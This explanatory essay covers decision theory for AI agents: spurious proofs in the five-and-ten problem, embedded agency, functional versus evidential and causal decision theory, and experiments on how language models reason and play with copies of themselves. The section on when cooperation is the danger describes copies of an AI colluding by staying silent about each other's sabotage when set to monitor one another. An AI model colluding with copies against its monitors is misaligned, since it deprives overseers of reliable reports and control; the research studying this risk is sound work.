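A repair designed for the logical version makes the agent first search for a proof that it will not take a particular bill. If it finds one, it takes that bill. Online discussions call this the "chicken rule", and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes it as a form of diagonalisation, a technique in logic for constructing something that contradicts every entry on a list.

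The rule blocks Löb's argument at the step where the agent takes the $5. If S were provable, the agent would take the $5, and the formal system could prove that the agent will not take the $10. A long enough initial search would find that proof, and the agent would then take the $10, making the proved statement false. So if the system is reliable, S is not provable, and the agent never has to take a bill it has proved it won't take. Garrabrant says that, given enough time, such an agent will prove the correct payoff for each bill.

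The method that gave bad advice about "return Low" has the same protection when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would never return some action, it could also prove that this action led to the best outcome, and so would have a reason to return that action. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but they note that it doesn't correct the method's advice about other programs.

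The rule can also fail when the agent proves its choice as part of a longer statement. In Garrabrant's example, the agent tries proofs in an order that never leads it to prove "I take the $5" but does lead it to prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule does not apply to the longer statement, which can complete Löb's argument just as well. A programmer can add more rules, but each one only excludes a known way of reaching a bad answer, and none defines what would happen if the agent took the other bill.

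### Where to cut the agent out

A causal theorist can reply that the five-and-ten problem comes from using the wrong kind of "if". We can instead intervene on the choice, as in Sjölander's model of smoking, by replacing A() in the universe program with 10 or 5. The program then returns whichever number we put in. This calculation doesn't use the agent's code, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent takes the $10. On this view, the example shows only that logical implication is a bad substitute for □→, and Gibbard and Harper never equated the two.

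Demski agrees that this works. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, he writes that an agent has already solved the problem if it can draw a boundary between itself and its environment, and that the aim is to do decision theory without such a boundary.

That is the aim because someone has to tell the agent where to cut its model. In the universe program, the agent's choice has its own name. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate model of a real machine would contain transistors, with no single part labelled "action", and that the agent might run on several machines at once. Its reasoning can also have physical effects. If some choices take more computation than others, an agent that might overheat needs to consider this, but a model that reduces the agent to a single node may omit the relevant facts.

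They also cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a makeshift radio that used tracks on the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. Drawing the boundary around the intended circuit would have left out part of what made it work.

For many AI systems, the designers can specify the boundary. The developers of a recommender, for example, know which variable holds the list of posts and can have the system treat it as free. The rejoinder matters more for a system that must locate itself in a learned model of the world, or that shares the world with copies of itself.

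Demski and Garrabrant use the example to illustrate "something confusing about determining the consequences of actions", not to predict that intelligent machines will fail to pick up $10 bills. They say the confusion remains even when the agent knows everything about its world. People make the choice easily. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd belief does no harm because they still take the $10. In comments, Demski adds the more practical concern that a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident, and says that someone once seriously proposed a similar design.

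### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work tries to build self-prediction into formal models of intelligent agents. Much of it starts from AIXI, an idealised agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei, it acts on its environment from outside. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers includes AIXI itself.

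*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of the AIXI agent that predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. The paper proves that some sequences of actions would prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment, in which each reward repeats the last action. This is a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. A standard correction, which makes the predicted probabilities add up to 1, restores learning in deterministic environments.

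*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and it presents two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. An agent using them would still need a separate account of what untaken acts would lead to. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) addresses world-models by representing the agent as a small machine that the environment itself simulates, so that the agent's size limits its memory and computation.

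The most developed proposal is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. Each hypothesis their agent considers is a complete "universe", including the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs about the universe using both its own actions and its observations.

To choose, the agent must evaluate actions it does not expect to take, so it faces the same division by zero. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every possible history a probability above zero. Adding one hypothesis in which everything happens at random meets this requirement. This makes the calculation possible, but the cosmic-ray objection still applies. When the agent supposes that it does something it almost never does, its beliefs shift towards whichever hypotheses made that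 action likely, and these may describe the consequences badly.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe. This guarantee covers only what actually happens, so an agent that has stopped taking the $10 could predict its actual history perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the $10.

The paper conditions on the agent's action, as EDT does, instead of using interventions, under which the agent would learn from its observations but not from its own choices. It gives two reasons. First, current AI models are trained to estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. Second, conditioning lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which makes possible some forms of cooperation that CDT rules out.

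## Two copies of one AI system and the choice of a decision theory

AI systems, unlike people, can face exact copies of themselves. A developer can run the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, on many machines at once, and anyone who obtains the weights can test in advance what the model will do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore expect AI systems to frequently face the situations in decision theorists' thought experiments. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that interacting agents already often run on the same family of models, partly because users want one of the few most capable models.

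In the five-and-ten problem, the agent had trouble separating itself from the rest of its world model. When the agent has copies, that model contains what Demski and Garrabrant call "several approximately you-shaped pieces", and the agent has to decide which of them change together when it considers a different choice.

### The payoffs

Suppose that two copies of a system play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They run on separate machines and cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects, and each cares only about its own points:

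| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate. The agent's act doesn't affect the copy's, so p is the same for both options:

U(cooperate) = 2p

U(defect) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting gains one point whatever p is, just as taking both boxes gains $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Both copies reason this way and get 1 point each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

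For EDT, let m be the probability that the two choices match:

V(cooperate) = 2m

V(defect) = 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m

Cooperating is better once m is above 0.75. If the choices match 95% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.9 points and defecting 1.1.

Shared weights don't guarantee this kind of evidence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the agent knows that each copy independently cooperates with 60% probability. Its own choice is then no evidence about the other copy's choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends defecting. The agent's choice is evidence about the copy only while the agent is unsure how systems like itself behave.

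### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Its copy computes the same function, so the agent compares a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect. It cooperates because it gets 2 points in the first world and 1 in the second.

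Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the copies *subjunctive dependence* and compare it to the link between two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will show the same sum if it is working, although neither affects the other. The same relation holds between an agent and Newcomb's predictor, because the predictor's accurate model of the agent in effect contains a copy of the agent's decision function.

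The relation is narrower than correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but it does not compute the agent's decision. An FDT agent therefore holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes, as a CDT agent would. Unlike a CDT agent, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

FDT also differs from EDT when the copies choose at random. If each cooperates with probability c, their average score is 1 + c. An FDT agent that can set c for both copies sets it to 1, even when EDT recommends defecting because the draws are independent.

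### Setting the act or the rule

MacDermott and colleagues show the differences by adding nodes for decision rules to a causal graph. In their graph of the two-copy case, the shared source code determines each copy's decision rule, each rule determines that copy's act, and the two acts determine the payoff.

Causal decision theory (CDT) models the agent's choice as an intervention that sets its act. This cuts the arrow from the agent's rule to its act in the causal graph, so supposing that the agent cooperates reveals nothing about the copy. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act and leaves every arrow in place, so cooperation is evidence about the agent's rule, and through it about the source code and then the copy's rule and act.

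FDT sets the agent's rule, but that isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation. Changing the rule could mean altering the program on one machine, which leaves the copy as it was, or changing what the code does wherever it runs. FDT needs the second meaning, so its graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the copy's rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this a *logical-causal* model because the arrow represents a logical connection rather than a physical signal.

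FDT has another unusual feature, which appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box *on seeing the million there*. An agent that sees the money learns nothing more about it from its own choice, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because it evaluates the rule without first taking account of what the agent has seen. This is called *updatelessness*, and CDT and EDT have updateless versions too:

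| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### Which theory should an AI system use?

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better when dealing with copies of themselves or with predictors. For a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that CDT and EDT agents receive $11,000 on average, while agents who take only one box when they see the million receive $990,010.

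Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent, before the predictor examines the agent, a binding commitment to take one box. The agent would accept, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse a commitment not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because that commitment would not prevent cancer. FDT agents behave as if they had already made the useful commitments.

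A causal theorist can accept all this and still recommend defecting, because cooperating later doesn't have the good effects that binding oneself early does. Likewise, a CDT agent that could edit its code before being copied would make the code cooperate, and both copies would get 2 points. An edit made after the copying would change only one copy, which would score 0 against the copy that still defects.

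Defenders of CDT also reject payoff as the test of a theory because, like Gibbard and Harper, they think Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone can invent a problem that rewards any bad rule, even one that picks the first option alphabetically. But they argue that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how it reasons, and that it is fair to hold an agent responsible for its choice.

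Developers choose a program before running copies of it, so they don't need to settle what makes an act rational. Their position is like that of the CDT agent who can still edit the code. If they want the copies to score well against each other, then by CDT's own calculation, they should write a program that cooperates.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how an FDT agent could learn what it needs. A CDT agent can get its probabilities from a randomised trial, provided that no predictor can foresee which agent gets which act. An EDT agent can get its probabilities by observing what similar agents choose and what they get. MacDermott and colleagues say there is no comparable procedure for discovering what would follow if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere. The problem resembles that of a program that can't evaluate an act it has proved it won't take. MacDermott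 and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed frequencies and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined.

### When cooperation is the danger

The payoff argument is based on the points the copies earn, but their developers may not want the copies to score highly. Suppose one copy writes software and another checks it for sabotage. Defecting then means reporting the other copy, and cooperating means staying silent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several safety proposals rely on AI systems policing each other. The proposals assume that the systems will reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, and that each system will then report the other. Agents that reason as EDT or FDT recommends might instead collude against their overseers.

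In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it tests its models' decision theory partly because models disposed towards EDT may cooperate with each other without communicating directly, which could make them less suitable for monitoring themselves. It adds that the same disposition might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

The danger depends on the systems' goals. Two copies that both have the goal of catching sabotage have no reason to hide it from their overseers, whichever decision theory they follow. Using a different model as the monitor should weaken the link between the two systems' choices but may not remove it. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors and strategic decisions.

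### What language models say

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test understanding, for example by asking what CDT would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would choose where CDT and EDT disagree. The researchers found that models that understood the theories better tended to favour EDT. Anthropic got the same result with its recent models, and found that letting a model do more computation before answering increased both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

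A high EDT score doesn't show that a model follows EDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, people who worked on the dataset explain that FDT and EDT give the same answer to nearly all of its questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

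One of those 12 responses concerns a blackmail problem. A company may have a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor may send it a letter demanding $100 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or if there is a scandal and the company will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because a company that gets the letter and pays learns that it has no scandal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a scandal is 1%. A company whose policy is to pay then loses $100.5 million on average, because it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, while one whose policy is to refuse loses $1.5 million. FDT therefore recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't prevent the scandal.

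Mythos 5 refused, but it recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wrote that the "expected answer" was no. It may have been trying to answer a test question correctly. Anthropic notes that it has no expert labels for FDT's answers, so these counts rely on the model's own account of the theory.

The results for the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit FDT less well. The dataset's creators counted 17 questions on which it did not fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also tested something else. They thought FDT and EDT gave the same answer on 13 of these, so most of the model's disagreements with EDT were also disagreements with FDT. One excluded question was whether a programming assistant must warn a user that her training program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. The dataset scores "no" as favouring CDT, but a model could give that answer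 without any view on decision theory.

### What language models do

A model that endorses cooperation in a philosophical discussion might still defect in a game. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collecting ten decisions per model at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

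Six models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated more as similarity rose, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate fell to zero as similarity rose further. Haiku 4.5 is smaller than the models in Anthropic's published counts, so its result doesn't show that any single model's actions differ from its statements.

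The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was self-interested, since it almost never appealed to the players' total score. The argument that similar reasoners would reach the same choice became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does.

Many models treated the similarity figure as the probability of a matching choice and assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating then earns an average of 2 points times the similarity, while defecting earns 1 point, so cooperating is better when the similarity is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if a player who doesn't match always makes the opposite choice. Under both assumptions, cooperating is better only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates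 by more than one half. The models' switching points are too spread out to show which assumption best describes them.

Other results suggest that the models often responded to the mention of a similarity score regardless of what it measured. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Another test's prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified this score as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the stated similarity was 100%.

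Kundu and colleagues then measured the similarity of five models from their answers to real tests and let them play using those scores. With scores based on moral questions, the players averaged 1.73 points, where full cooperation would give 2 and full defection 1. With scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers often differed, they averaged 1.02. When the models instead judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they rated themselves much more alike and averaged 1.62.

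### What training rewards

Training might push models towards CDT regardless of how they answer questions about it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their environments, rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their example of a self-driving car, driving carefully reduces accidents on any one day, but other drivers cut in front of this type of car more often once they learn that it is always careful.

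They proved that if such an agent keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, roughly in Harper's sense. This means that each action the agent takes is best, given that it follows the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Against another player who follows the same policy, the agent's policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium.

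If both copies cooperate with probability c, an agent that records its rewards will find that cooperating earns 2c on average and defecting earns 2c + 1. It therefore defects more often, and since its copy has the same policy, c falls for both. Their average score, 1 + c, drops towards 1. The agent correctly measures which action earns more at every step, but it never compares a policy of cooperating with a policy of defecting.

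An agent that stops exploring can escape this, because if it always takes one box, it may never discover that taking both would earn more under its current policy. Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do that.

Anthropic mentions a similar argument that reinforcement learning might favour CDT, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward. But in Anthropic's own results, more capable models agree more with EDT. The argument and the results are compatible if little of the models' training involves copies or predictors, since the two theories recommend the same acts in most other tasks. Language models also learn from text that includes arguments about decision theory, whereas the agents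 that Bell and colleagues studied learn only from rewards.

The way developers calculate rewards can also affect which decision theory an agent follows. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate that score. Developers who train a system on approval, as in the MONA experiments, may therefore influence its decision theory through their choice of overseer.

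Another approach is to build agents that evaluate whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent that can't assign probabilities to some possibilities prepares for the worst of them. They tested it on a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The agent took only the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy in that range.

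The agent took one box because its model let the prediction depend on its policy. It didn't have to discover this policy through experience, because the model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Preparing for the worst case didn't produce the result either, because with only one possible environment, the method reduces to ordinary expected value.

An agent without that information would have to try different policies and compare their results. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which researchers randomly assign agents decision rules instead of single acts. With copies, the researchers would also have to choose whether to assign each rule to one copy or both. Defecting earns a point more than cooperating if they change one copy at a time, but a point less if they change both together.
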